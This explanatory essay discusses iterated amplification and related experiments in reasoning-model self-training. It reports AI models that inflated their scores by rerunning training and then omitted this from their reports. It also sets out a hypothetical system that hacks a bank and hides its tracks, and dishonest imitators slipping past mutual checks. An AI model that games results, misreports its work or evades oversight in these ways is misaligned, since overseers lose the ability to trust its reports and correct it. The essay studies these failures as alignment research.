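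One way to make up a question at random is to think of another question and pick one of its sub-questions. Suppose people do this half the time and each question has 16 sub-questions. A sub-question is then simpler than the original if someone who sees only the sub-question would have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original. "When did this happen?" easily meets this condition because it could come from a great many questions, but a sub-question that repeats most of the original would not. Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and hoped for a better one.

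Experiments can partly answer whether simple questions are safe. Christiano felt fairly confident that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but not at all confident about 10³⁰. Someone who tries a new question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 in a working year, so 100 million would take about 500 years of work. He expected deliberate searches to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as fast as random testing, so a small team could do the test.

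### Arguments that are too persuasive

Hiding words from the agents can't protect them against a bad argument, because someone eventually has to evaluate the argument. Christiano imagines an argument by a very intelligent system that would convince A of something false. The agents could ask whether conclusion x follows from premises a and b, with pointers in place of the content, instead of reading the argument and relying on intuition. Someone would then decide whether the record of these steps justifies the conclusion.

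This could go wrong if one of the steps is itself unreasonably persuasive, in which case the agents can break that step down further. The record as a whole could also be misleading. In the worst case, an argument convinces people, still convinces them when they examine how they evaluated it, and convinces them again when they examine that examination. Repeating the process would then not make the attack any harder to find, so such an argument would be an obstruction.

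Christiano found it hard to think of a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that passed all these checks should count as bad. That seems too generous, because people could have the same blind spot at every level, just as fifteen models can choose the same wrong answer to a legal question.

He later added a note to his post saying that meta-execution can't amplify security on its own, though he still considered the basic approach plausible. A commenter pointed out one difficulty. A system of agents that can pass messages and store results can run any program, so a carefully designed input could make the whole system carry out an attacker's program without showing any single agent something harmful. Limiting what each agent sees may even make this worse, because no agent sees enough of the input to recognise the attack.

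### What inexact copying can lose

After amplification, a learner has to replace the slow group. Yudkowsky thought that copying people exactly was the most interesting idea in Christiano's approach, because an exact copy of a trustworthy person is just as trustworthy. A learner that maximises people's approval might not be trustworthy, even if the people are.

He called the difficulty "X-and-only-X". His Rubik's Cube program can pass every test of solving cubes (X) and still have a hidden side effect (Y), such as sending phone signals. Exact imitation avoids this problem, because the copy does only what the person would have done.

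Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build an AI that imitates a person exactly. Exact imitation is often harder than outperforming the person. For example, it is easier to build a Go program that beats a famous player than one whose games an expert couldn't tell from that player's own. He expected that an AI able to imitate people this closely would already be extremely powerful, and that developers would have to trust it before they had a method for making such systems trustworthy.

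Copies could also be inexact in different ways. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with a slightly lower IQ would probably be safe. But a copy that merely passes as human in conversation could have any purpose that people can't detect.

Comparing a copy with real people might not reveal such a purpose. Yudkowsky imagined a group that sends a quadrillion messages, where tampering with a billion of them, or one in a million, is enough to corrupt the result. As he understood Christiano's plans at the time, a million imitators would check each other. He estimated that exposing the dishonest ones would take at least 14 million samples, each a day of somebody's work. Christiano guessed that a few samples per dishonest imitator might be enough. He had also become pessimistic about using many imitators this way.

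In his reply, Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation. He hoped instead to detect harmful side effects through informed oversight and to use other techniques to find situations where the learner is especially likely to behave badly. The copies could then be much less competent than people and make mistakes "all over the place", as long as they never optimised for something harmful. Amplification would have to make up for their lack of competence.

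Allowing inexact imitation makes the goal more realistic, but it relies much more on oversight. Exact imitation would give people a reason to trust the learner without looking inside it. Without that, they need some way to tell a mistake from a harmful aim, even though both can produce the same answer.

### Does helpfulness survive small inputs?

Wei Dai, who came up with the example of the French translator, later applied it to helpfulness. Translators can use their knowledge of French only when they see a whole sentence. Similarly, people may be able to use their sense of what would help someone only when they see the whole request and know who is asking and why. If the group splits requests into small pieces for security, its members may be unable to use that sense.

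Dai expected the resulting system to take everything too literally. Many sentences have more than one meaning, and someone with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice this. Being helpful also means balancing what the user asked for against what they would object to and how much control they want to keep. Dai doubted that people could explain how they do this clearly enough to divide it into steps.

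Christiano had proposed that the system could regain lost translation skills by learning from outside sources. Dai thought this would bring the problem back. If the system learns what helpfulness means from long conversations with people, it may manipulate them and then learn from their distorted answers. If it keeps the conversations short, it again misses what people can express only in context. Dai saw no clear way for the system to learn corrigibility safely.

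In the discussion that followed, Dai described a user who asks a system for help making money. The system hacks into the user's bank without leaving a trace, because it doesn't know that this is against his morals. Christiano called this a failure of competence, and thought a reasonably capable system could avoid it. It would be a failure of corrigibility, he said, if the system had covered its tracks because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He hoped that a sufficiently competent system that avoided failures of corrigibility would let people correct its other mistakes over time.

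The distinction helps us decide what a policy has to keep through every round. Christiano needs it to keep only a tendency to be honest and to leave the user able to intervene, not a complete understanding of human values. Dai's worry applies to that tendency too, because a system has to understand a situation quite well to know which actions would take control away from the user. The consultancy experiment gives the worry some support, since agents with narrow tasks were less likely to consider ethics than agents who saw the whole proposal. But the stronger results with Opus 4.5 suggest that the loss isn't inevitable, and neither experiment divided the work nearly as finely as meta-execution would.

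## What happens when real models are amplified and retrained?

Christiano's loop combines dividing the work with training. He and colleagues at OpenAI tried both together in 2018, using small computational puzzles because a program could generate the right answers. The researchers could use those answers to measure the progress of the network they trained by amplification, but they never trained it on them.

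### The 2018 experiments

One puzzle is like following a card through repeats of the same shuffle. A permutation σ gives the new position of each of 64 cards after one shuffle. Given σ, the network has to compute σᵏ(x), the position where the card at x ends up after k shuffles, for k up to 63.

H, the part a person would play, was a hand-coded algorithm. It could look up the effect of a single shuffle and always got the right result. For anything more, it followed two rules:

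σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Suppose the question is where a card will be after 13 shuffles. H asks A where the card will be after six shuffles and gets the position y. H then asks where a card at y will be after six more, and gets z. Finally, H looks up where one shuffle moves a card at z.

H can work out two or three shuffles with look-ups alone, so A learns those first. With A's help, H can then answer questions about four to seven shuffles, and A learns those too. The next rounds extend this to up to 15, 31 and 63 shuffles. Following the rules all the way down for 63 shuffles takes 63 look-ups, so the rules save no work without training, but with a trained A, H needs only two questions and one look-up.

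The other puzzles follow the same pattern.

| Puzzle | Question | How H divides it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffles | Where is x after k shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Assignments | What is the value of x, if x = f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
| Patterns | What do the values of f add up to over all strings matching a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first \* with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
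| Labels | Which label belongs to the tree containing x? | Find a point on the way to the label and ask about that | 20,000 |
| Routes | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first stop on the way, ask how far t is from there, and add one | 24,000 |

Four processes ran in parallel throughout training:

1. H answers questions with A's help, and the system records every sub-question and reply.
2. A second network, H′, learns from these records to predict H's decisions.
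3. H′ answers many more questions with A's help.
4. A learns to give the resulting answers directly.

H′, a network trained to imitate H, matters because a real person couldn't answer millions of questions. Learning how a person divides a question and combines the replies takes far fewer examples than learning the whole task. H handled at most 24,000 queries per puzzle, while a network trained on the right answers needed tens of millions of examples.

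A learned to solve all five puzzles, and at worst it learned modestly more slowly than the network trained on the right answers. It needed about twice as much computation per question, because H′ and A had to produce each answer before A could learn it.

Errors could easily have built up from one level to the next. If A is right about six shuffles 99% of the time, both replies in the 13-shuffle example are right only about 98% of the time, and if nothing reduced the errors, accuracy would fall to about 85% four levels up. A was always less accurate than the amplified policy it copied, which was slightly less accurate than A had been one level below. But the losses stayed small enough for A to learn the hardest questions. To keep training stable, the researchers had H′ consult an average of A's recent versions, so that a bad update couldn't immediately affect the next answers.

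The experiment partly answers the worry that a tree of questions, unlike a game of Go, has no winner. Training didn't drift even though no external score guided A. However, the puzzles made this easier. Answers about two and three shuffles come directly from true look-ups, and every other answer follows from those by an exact rule, so only the right answers are consistent with H's rules. Nobody has such rules for comparing two transit systems, the realistic example that Christiano and colleagues work out in an appendix. They break the comparison into questions about routes, costs and delays, but someone still has to decide how much each matters.

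The researchers also chose the training questions to cover every sub-question H would ask. If H were a real person, the designer would have to anticipate those sub-questions. The results concern only capability, because none of the puzzles involves a value judgement or gives the network a chance to mislead anyone.

### Summaries of whole books

OpenAI next tried a task whose results people have to judge. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise books that averaged more than 100,000 words, although it could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time. Christiano and Jan Leike managed the team.

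A fixed program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined the summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. This repeated until one summary remained. The model's input also included earlier summaries from the same level, which covered what had already happened in the story.

People first wrote example summaries for the model to copy. They then compared pairs of its summaries, and the model was trained on a reward that predicted their choices. To judge a higher-level summary, people checked it against the lower-level summaries it was made from, so they didn't have to read the book. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

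For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, because GPT-3 had not seen them in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like a list of events.

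The whole-book summaries scored lower than the model's work on any single step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A person judging the next level's summary would see the proposal in the lower summary and have no reason to mark it as a mistake. Other losses are harder to trace, such as a growing resentment that may show only in small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary.

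Training on the upper levels was also disappointing. A model trained on only the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well as one trained on whole books, and the last model trained on whole books was noticeably worse than the one before it. One possible cause is that each round of training changes the lower summaries, so the model at the upper levels works with text unlike what it trained on. This could affect any amplification loop, because every new A gives people different answers to build on.

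Training a model to summarise a whole book in one step would have completed the distillation, but Wu and colleagues did not do this. Such a model would have needed a much larger context window and saved little computation, since most of the computation goes into summarising the original passages.

The book experiment comes closer than the puzzles to testing a model's aims, because people's judgement defined a good summary at every level. It shows that this judgement can guide a model through a task that the judges haven't seen as a whole, though with substantial losses. It doesn't show whether the model was trying to inform its readers or only to produce summaries they would prefer.

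### Training on a model's own reasoning

Today's reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The extra steps use more computation and usually lead to a better answer, so they amplify the model in Christiano's broad sense. Developers then train the model on its own successful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did this.

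They started with a model that had learned only to predict text. It made 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, coding or logic, and a program checked the final answers. Each attempt also earned a reward for using the required format. The training method compares an attempt's reward r with the rewards of the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

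Without the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the reasoning in the right attempts more likely. Like repeated sampling, this training doesn't help when all 16 attempts are wrong, because they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem.

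The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and reached 86.7% with a majority vote among 16 attempts. Nobody had shown it how to reason, but during training it wrote much longer solutions and increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, the researchers began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and repeated the reinforcement learning. They then had the model produce many solutions, selected good ones, and trained on those and other material, about 800,000 examples in total according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. This process closely matches amplification by repeated sampling followed by distillation. A last stage of reinforcement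 learning covered both reasoning and general requests.

No program could check the answers to general requests, so the researchers used DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, as a judge. It compared each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. Averaging the results, as the researchers did, is a mild form of amplification. They then trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs where the difference was clear. They used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Guo and colleagues expect machines to surpass people at any task that a program can reliably check, and consider tasks without such a check an open problem.

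Better reasoning didn't automatically make the intermediate versions of R1 more helpful. The first stage of reasoning training raised the AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests in which another AI judges how useful a response is, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The last stage, which included preference rewards, raised these two scores from 62.1 to 87.6 and from 75.6 to 92.3. These tests measure how highly the judging AI rates a response, so they can't show what the model is trying to do either.

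DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on R1's reasoning, and they reasoned better than the original instruction-tuned versions. Developers call this distillation too, but the small models still write out the long reasoning, and they take less compute to run because they have fewer parameters. In the distillation step of Christiano's loop, the new policy would learn to give the answer without writing out the reasoning.

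### Learning to skip the reasoning

In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord explains how developers could carry out that missing step. They would start with a model such as GPT-4o, let it reason at length, and train a second model to give the same final answers directly. The second model could then reason at length about harder problems, and developers could train a third model on its answers.

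Ord estimates the value of longer reasoning in terms of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Using ten times as much computation to answer a question often helps as much as using 3 to 10 times as much for pre-training. His rule of thumb, in powers of ten, is

effective increase = increase in pre-training + 0.7 × increase in computation per answer.

By this rule, using 10,000 times as much computation on each answer helps about as much as increasing pre-training 630-fold. So if a model could learn to skip the reasoning without doing much worse, even a few rounds of amplification and retraining might make a large difference. But the rule is rough, and many methods stop improving well before they use 10,000 times as much computation.

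Ord wasn't sure that the loop would work for language models, because it might level off quickly, need ever larger networks, take too long per round or require years of engineering. AlphaGo Zero shows that the loop can produce large gains in a game, but even there, retraining didn't capture everything the search could do. The final network had a rating of 3,055 without search, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with it.

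Eight months later, Ord tried to measure how much of the improvement in reasoning models remains when they answer briefly. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumed was its starting point. He estimated how well Sonnet 3.7 would do if it wrote no more than Sonnet 3.5, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

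| Test | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the longest reasoning was about 30 times as long as the older model's, and users pay for that reasoning with every question. Reinforcement learning seems to have made this model much easier to amplify while improving its quick answers only a little. But Ord studied one pair of models from one company, and his estimate depends on an assumption about how they are related. The analysis also doesn't test the loop he described earlier, because nothing suggests that Anthropic trained Sonnet 3.7 to skip its reasoning.

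### Majority vote as the teacher

DeepSeek's checker had the right answers, but most of the tasks that led Christiano to propose amplification have no such checker. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple loop that needs no checker. The model answers a question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. In amplification terms, A⁺ is a vote among copies of A, and A then learns to match the winning answer.

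Researchers trained models directly on test questions, without giving them the answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. Its average over three mathematics tests and one science test rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on the science test fell slightly. On another set of competition problems, a smaller model's single attempts after training were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its majority vote had been before training.

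This last result is surprising. If training on one question didn't affect answers to others, it would only make the model more likely to give the answer it already gave most often. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a version of this, in which the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1 during training, whether or not that answer is right. The trained model could then never do better than a majority vote over unlimited samples from the original model. But what a model learns from one question can change its answers to others. If training on questions where the majority is right improves its algebra, its most common answer may change on a question where the majority was wrong.

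Zuo and colleagues also noticed that most rewards were correct even when the label was wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. The wrong answers varied so much that most of them didn't match the wrong label, so they correctly got no reward.

Most rewards can be accurate even when training reinforces a wrong answer. Suppose that 10 of 64 attempts give the same wrong answer, 4 give the right one and the other 50 are all different. The wrong answer wins the vote. The 50 scattered attempts correctly get a reward of 0, so 78% of the rewards are right. But every reward of 1 goes to the wrong answer, and training makes that answer more likely. The accurate rewards for scattered mistakes can't correct this, so the benefit has to come from other questions, where the vote is right.

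The gains were also smaller on harder problems. Zuo and colleagues divided 500 mathematics problems into five difficulty levels and trained a small model on each level separately. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and by 17 on the hardest. They attribute the smaller gain to the model not knowing enough to get started on the hardest problems. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the related reason that on complex problems the most common answer may reflect a systematic error.

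### When agreement replaces accuracy

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, ran a similar loop for longer, using the same Qwen model with 32 attempts per question. They tested the model on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, its best performance was about equal to that of a model trained on the correct answers.

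On the third, harder set, accuracy at first rose just as quickly. It peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on the right answers kept improving. The same happened on one of the easier sets when training ran for more than two passes through the data.

As accuracy collapsed, the model's reward suddenly rose. The researchers read its output and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This earned a high reward because when all 32 attempts end with the same answer, that answer wins the vote and every attempt scores 1, whatever the question.

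A policy that always gives one answer is a fixed point of majority voting, because a vote among its copies changes nothing. It is consistent but wrong, like the policy that wrongly claims an endless program will stop. Shafayat and colleagues trained a network to agree with its own amplified answers, and it learned the easiest way to do so, which was to always give one answer. This happened because the reward had stopped measuring what the researchers wanted, and it didn't require the model to become malicious.

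They could keep most of the benefit by stopping training early, but they decided when to stop by using a small set of questions with known answers, which brings back an external check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also adds outside evidence, using tools to verify answers so that a popular wrong answer no longer gains votes each round. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if the agreement is strong, and also uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. This should help when the model is unsure, but not with an error that nearly all copies share.

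Researchers still have little theory to predict when the votes will be reliable enough. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) describes the lack of a formal account as an obstacle to designing such methods.

Voting is a crude form of amplification, and a loop with people might not fail in the same way. A person would notice at once if every question got the same answer. In the 2018 puzzles, H also combined different pieces of information, and a constant answer would have contradicted its look-ups. Still, the collapse shows that early improvement is weak evidence of later stability. Yudkowsky made the same point about his imaginary Go program.

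### New ability or more frequent success?

Researchers disagree about whether the training in these experiments gives a model new abilities or makes it use its existing abilities more often. The answer affects how far amplification can go, because a loop that only makes existing successes more frequent would eventually reach the limit of what the first model could ever do.

One way to test this is to give both models many attempts. Suppose that before training, a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate in a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained one would solve only the first, so by this measure training has made the model less capable.

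Several of the results above fit the view that training mostly brings out existing abilities. Guo and colleagues think R1's starting model already had great potential for reasoning, and they note that its training data contained a lot of mathematics and code. It could therefore produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Zuo and colleagues found the smallest gains where the model had the least prior knowledge.

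Longer reasoning complicates this view. A model that learns to check its work and try another method can solve problems that it could not have solved in a few lines. This could be called a new ability or a better use of old ones. In *TTRL*, the trained model beat the starting model's majority vote, but that doesn't show which description is right, because the correct answers may already have been among the 64 attempts without being the most common. A more convincing test would use problems that the trained model solves but the starting model never does, even in a very large number of attempts.

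In the 2018 puzzles, the network clearly gained a new ability. It began by answering at random and learned to follow a card through 63 shuffles, because H combined answers the network could already give into ones it couldn't. But the decomposition came from outside the network, and someone has to find one for each new kind of task.

The distinction may also matter less in practice. If a model finds a solution once in a million attempts, raising that rate to one in two makes a useless ability useful, even though it doesn't remove a blind spot. In amplification, the next round can build on an answer only if A gives it reliably enough for people to use.

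### Learning from feedback

A newer method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), gives the model something to learn from even when every attempt fails. The model receives feedback on its earlier failures, such as a program's error message, and can use it to better predict what to write next. The model then learns to make the same predictions without the feedback. *Test-Time Self-Distillation*, presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, uses SDPO to keep training a model on a single hard problem.

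SDPO is very close to Christiano's preprocessing scheme followed by distillation. The feedback is the hint, the model with the hint is A⁺, and the next A learns to imitate A⁺ without the hint. The main difference is that SDPO's hint comes from the outside world, whereas Christiano's first agent would have to write it using only what it already knows. This gives SDPO a more stable basis for learning, but limits it to tasks where failed attempts can get informative feedback.

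Training against a measurable target has also produced results better than the best human work. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes TTT-Discover, a January 2026 method that continues to train a model while it works on a problem. The method improved a program used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, by more than 15% over the best human versions. The engineers who set the task thought it used a strategy similar to that of the best human programmers but executed it better.

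Mathematics allows an even stricter check. In 2026, AI systems used large amounts of computation to solve famous open problems, and computer proof checkers confirmed some of the proofs. If the formal statement correctly expresses the problem and the checker accepts the proof, people can use the result without trusting the AI system or knowing what goals, if any, it has.

These results are therefore impressive as demonstrations of capability, but they provide almost no evidence about whether amplification preserves aims. They also don't show how to define a goal, because people had already specified exactly what counts as a solution.

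### Research without an easy check

Designing a new way to train AI models is a harder test, because a good score can come from a real discovery, luck or an old idea under a new name. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment on whether models can make such a discovery themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had to invent a training method that did better than a strong existing one. Owen and Bye chose SDPO as the human result to match, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

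Neither method came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye reduced the figure to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains from repeated runs. Sol seemed to have achieved that 15% by copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial version of SDPO without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments had negative results. Neither matched the original result, so part of the difficulty was in making the idea work.

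This is one task with a few attempts, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving very quickly. But other evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In two case studies, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation to work on the central question of an unpublished paper. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which discusses the case studies, argues that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks with easily verified answers.

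*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It describes a system that chooses a research idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of the system's papers passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so this shows that the system can produce an acceptable paper, a much lower standard than matching a valuable discovery.

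Owen and Bye's experiment also provides evidence about the models' honesty. When Sol and Fable 5 failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation in the scores. If each run of a useless method is equally likely to score above or below the method's true level, the best of eight runs has about a 99.6% chance of scoring above it. The models' notes show that both knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was running them "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned the reruns only briefly, and Sol's left them out.

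Both reports also described their methods in detail but barely mentioned that the methods did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye couldn't tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The experiments on o3 suggest that training on rewards might cause such behaviour, but this experiment can't show that it did, because it didn't compare the models before and after training.

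Evaluations of new models often leave such questions aside. METR (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, wrote that its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on capabilities rather than alignment, and that it considered alignment less important for catastrophic risk from current models. The two are hard to separate in amplification. Someone who asks A to compare two training methods needs A to mention the eight runs, because a tree of questions can pass an inflated score upwards as easily as it passed on the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*.

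## Is this easier than building an aligned AI from nothing, and what would the answer show?

In 2016, Christiano gave two reasons to expect amplification to be easier than alignment as a whole. First, amplification starts with a policy only slightly weaker than the one it aims for, whereas someone building an aligned AI from nothing has no good policy to start from. Second, the finished AI has to be fast, but A⁺ may take a day to do what A does in a second. He thought these seemed like large advantages, but allowed that they might turn out not to be significant.

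### A slightly weaker policy to start from

Rohin Shah replied that starting from a weaker policy doesn't by itself make the problem any easier. Suppose someone found an efficient procedure that improves any policy a little. They could apply it repeatedly to a neural network with random weights and end up with an excellent policy, so the procedure would already solve the whole problem.

This argument needs a procedure that improves every policy, including useless ones, but some procedures work only from a good start. For example, voting among three copies before each of ten decisions makes a policy more reliable only if it fails less than about once in 30 decisions. A policy with random weights would not be that reliable. Shah allowed for this by saying that the assumption is more powerful if the starting policy is much stronger and already aligned, like a person who reads short inputs and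 works for a short time. Christiano's loop starts this way because people do all the work in the first round.

Proof by induction has a similar structure. Once a mathematician has checked the first case, proving that each case implies the next is enough to prove the whole theorem. People use induction because this step is often easier to find than a direct proof. Shah's argument shows that a universal improvement procedure would be worth as much as a full solution, but not that it would be as hard to discover.

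He found the extra time and computation more promising. He was fairly optimistic that a person who thinks for a long time could exceed the human performance of the day, but amplification requires more, because the person has to do it in a particular structured way.

The benefit of a factor of 86,400 depends on whether a person or copies of A do the work. A person who spends 30 seconds on each reply from A can use only 2,880 replies in a day, or 960 in an eight-hour shift. Copies of A that consult each other don't have this limit. By Ord's rough rule for language models, 86,400 times as much computation per answer would help about as much as 2,900 times as much pre-training, but many methods stop improving long before they reach that much computation.

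### Does the cost return in training?

Developers need the slow policy's work only once, when they train a fast policy on it, so they can spread that computation over every later use. Suppose training takes 100,000 examples, each of which needs a day of computation, and people then use the trained policy ten billion times for one second each. The examples add about 0.86 seconds of computation to each use, or less than a hundredth of a second if there are a trillion uses. If each example took a day of a person's work instead, the examples would take about 400 working years, so developers would also need a network that imitates the person, as in the 2018 experiments.

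In *Directions and desiderata*, Christiano says he would count an alignment method as a success if its share of the total resources falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. For example, alignment might add 10 units of resources to a system that needs 100, but only 100 units to one that needs 10,000. The increase would then fall from 10% to 1%. A method that always doubles the resources needed would fail this test. Amplification roughly doubled the computation per question in the 2018 experiments, but those puzzles were too small to show whether the share would shrink.

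He set this standard because of competition. If safe systems are less efficient, then by default whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient ones. Preventing this would take regulation within countries and agreements between them, which are harder to achieve the greater the loss of efficiency. In his 2018 exchange with Yudkowsky, he wrote that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about nearly everything else, but he was willing to consider a slowdown of about twentyfold.

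Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) distinguishes two ways a method can be uncompetitive. It may be so expensive to train that a team with a reasonable lead would lose that lead by using it, or the finished system may be unable to do the jobs people want advanced AI for. Hubinger thought that a version of amplification that trains a model to copy the amplified policy would probably be affordable for tasks that mainly require thinking, but not for fine motor control. The finished system could still be unable to do what people want from advanced AI if hard problems take flashes of insight that a tree of people can't reproduce.

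Ofer, the commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* who considered safe retraining the hardest part, gave an aligned system only a 3% chance of taking at most 10% longer to develop than an unrestricted one, and a 30% chance of taking at most ten times as long. (These are development times, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing how much computation a system needs.)

In principle, developers who may use any training method can't do worse than those who use only trusted methods, since they could also choose the trusted ones. But the gap could be large or small, and Ofer knew of no strong evidence either way. He concluded that amplification might be the most promising approach available but would probably still need help from governments.

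Another participant pointed out that a lack of progress would be hard to interpret. It could mean that safe and competitive AI is too difficult, or that researchers chose the wrong approach, weren't good enough or started too early.

### What would failure show?

The same difficulty affects the boldest claim in the 2016 post. Christiano suggested that if amplification is the "hard part" of value alignment, then alignment is essentially orthogonal to the algorithmic challenge of building an intelligence. In other words, progress on one would do little for the other. He didn't spell out the reasoning, but it seems to go like this:

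1. Amplification is the alignment problem with two burdens removed, because it supplies a good policy to start from and allows the result to be slow.
2. Suppose that amplification turns out to be about as hard as the whole problem anyway.
3. Then those two burdens are not what makes alignment hard.
4. The challenge of building an intelligence consists mostly of those burdens, since engineers have to get capable behaviour from nothing and get it cheaply.
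5. So whatever makes alignment hard is separate from whatever makes intelligence hard to build.

Step 3 follows only if the burdens are gone. Suppose a task takes a million seconds of A's time and can't be done in parallel. That is eleven and a half days, so amplification would fail at the task, but the failure would only show that one day wasn't enough.

Step 4 is the weakest, because amplification can also fail for a reason unrelated to values. Some knowledge is hard to divide, as in the examples of the French translator and the relativity textbook. A theory of how to divide such knowledge would probably also help people build intelligent systems, so in this case the two problems would be closely connected.

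Tasks with checkable answers could help researchers tell these explanations apart. If groups fail even at writing programs that a computer can test, the problem is dividing the work. If they succeed at those tasks but fail at planning cities, a problem with values is more likely, though city planning is also harder to divide. The relay programmers failed at most of their problems, although these had definite answers. This suggests dividing the work is a large part of the difficulty, at least in ten-minute shifts.

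The conclusion also conflicts with a view that Christiano attributed to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP. In this view, being a fast, smart agent is closely tied to what the agent uses its intelligence for. If so, nobody can work out the goals separately and add them to an intelligent system later, even if amplification works. Christiano's research aimed to separate intelligence from goals, through training that would keep a network's knowledge of the world and discard any harmful goals that came with it.

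If amplification instead proves easy (Christiano thought in 2016 that "good enough" solutions might already exist), people could build a slow policy that behaves well, and the remaining difficulty would be replacing it with a fast one. They would still have to explain how a network can learn from A⁺ without acquiring other aims, and how a judge can notice what the network leaves out of its answers. They would also need to know why amplification had been easy. If it worked because the people in the tree already had good judgement about the questions they faced, it might stop working on questions unlike any people have faced before.

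### Other candidates for the hard part

A year after the post, Christiano divided alignment research into three areas. Reliability means getting systems to behave acceptably in the worst case, not only in situations like those in training. Oversight means finding objectives that lead a policy to do what people intend. Amplification means surpassing human performance without abandoning human preferences. Reliability looked really hard to him, although researchers understood the problem fairly well. Methods for oversight seemed much closer to working. He found it "completely unclear" how hard amplification was, and hardly anyone was studying it.

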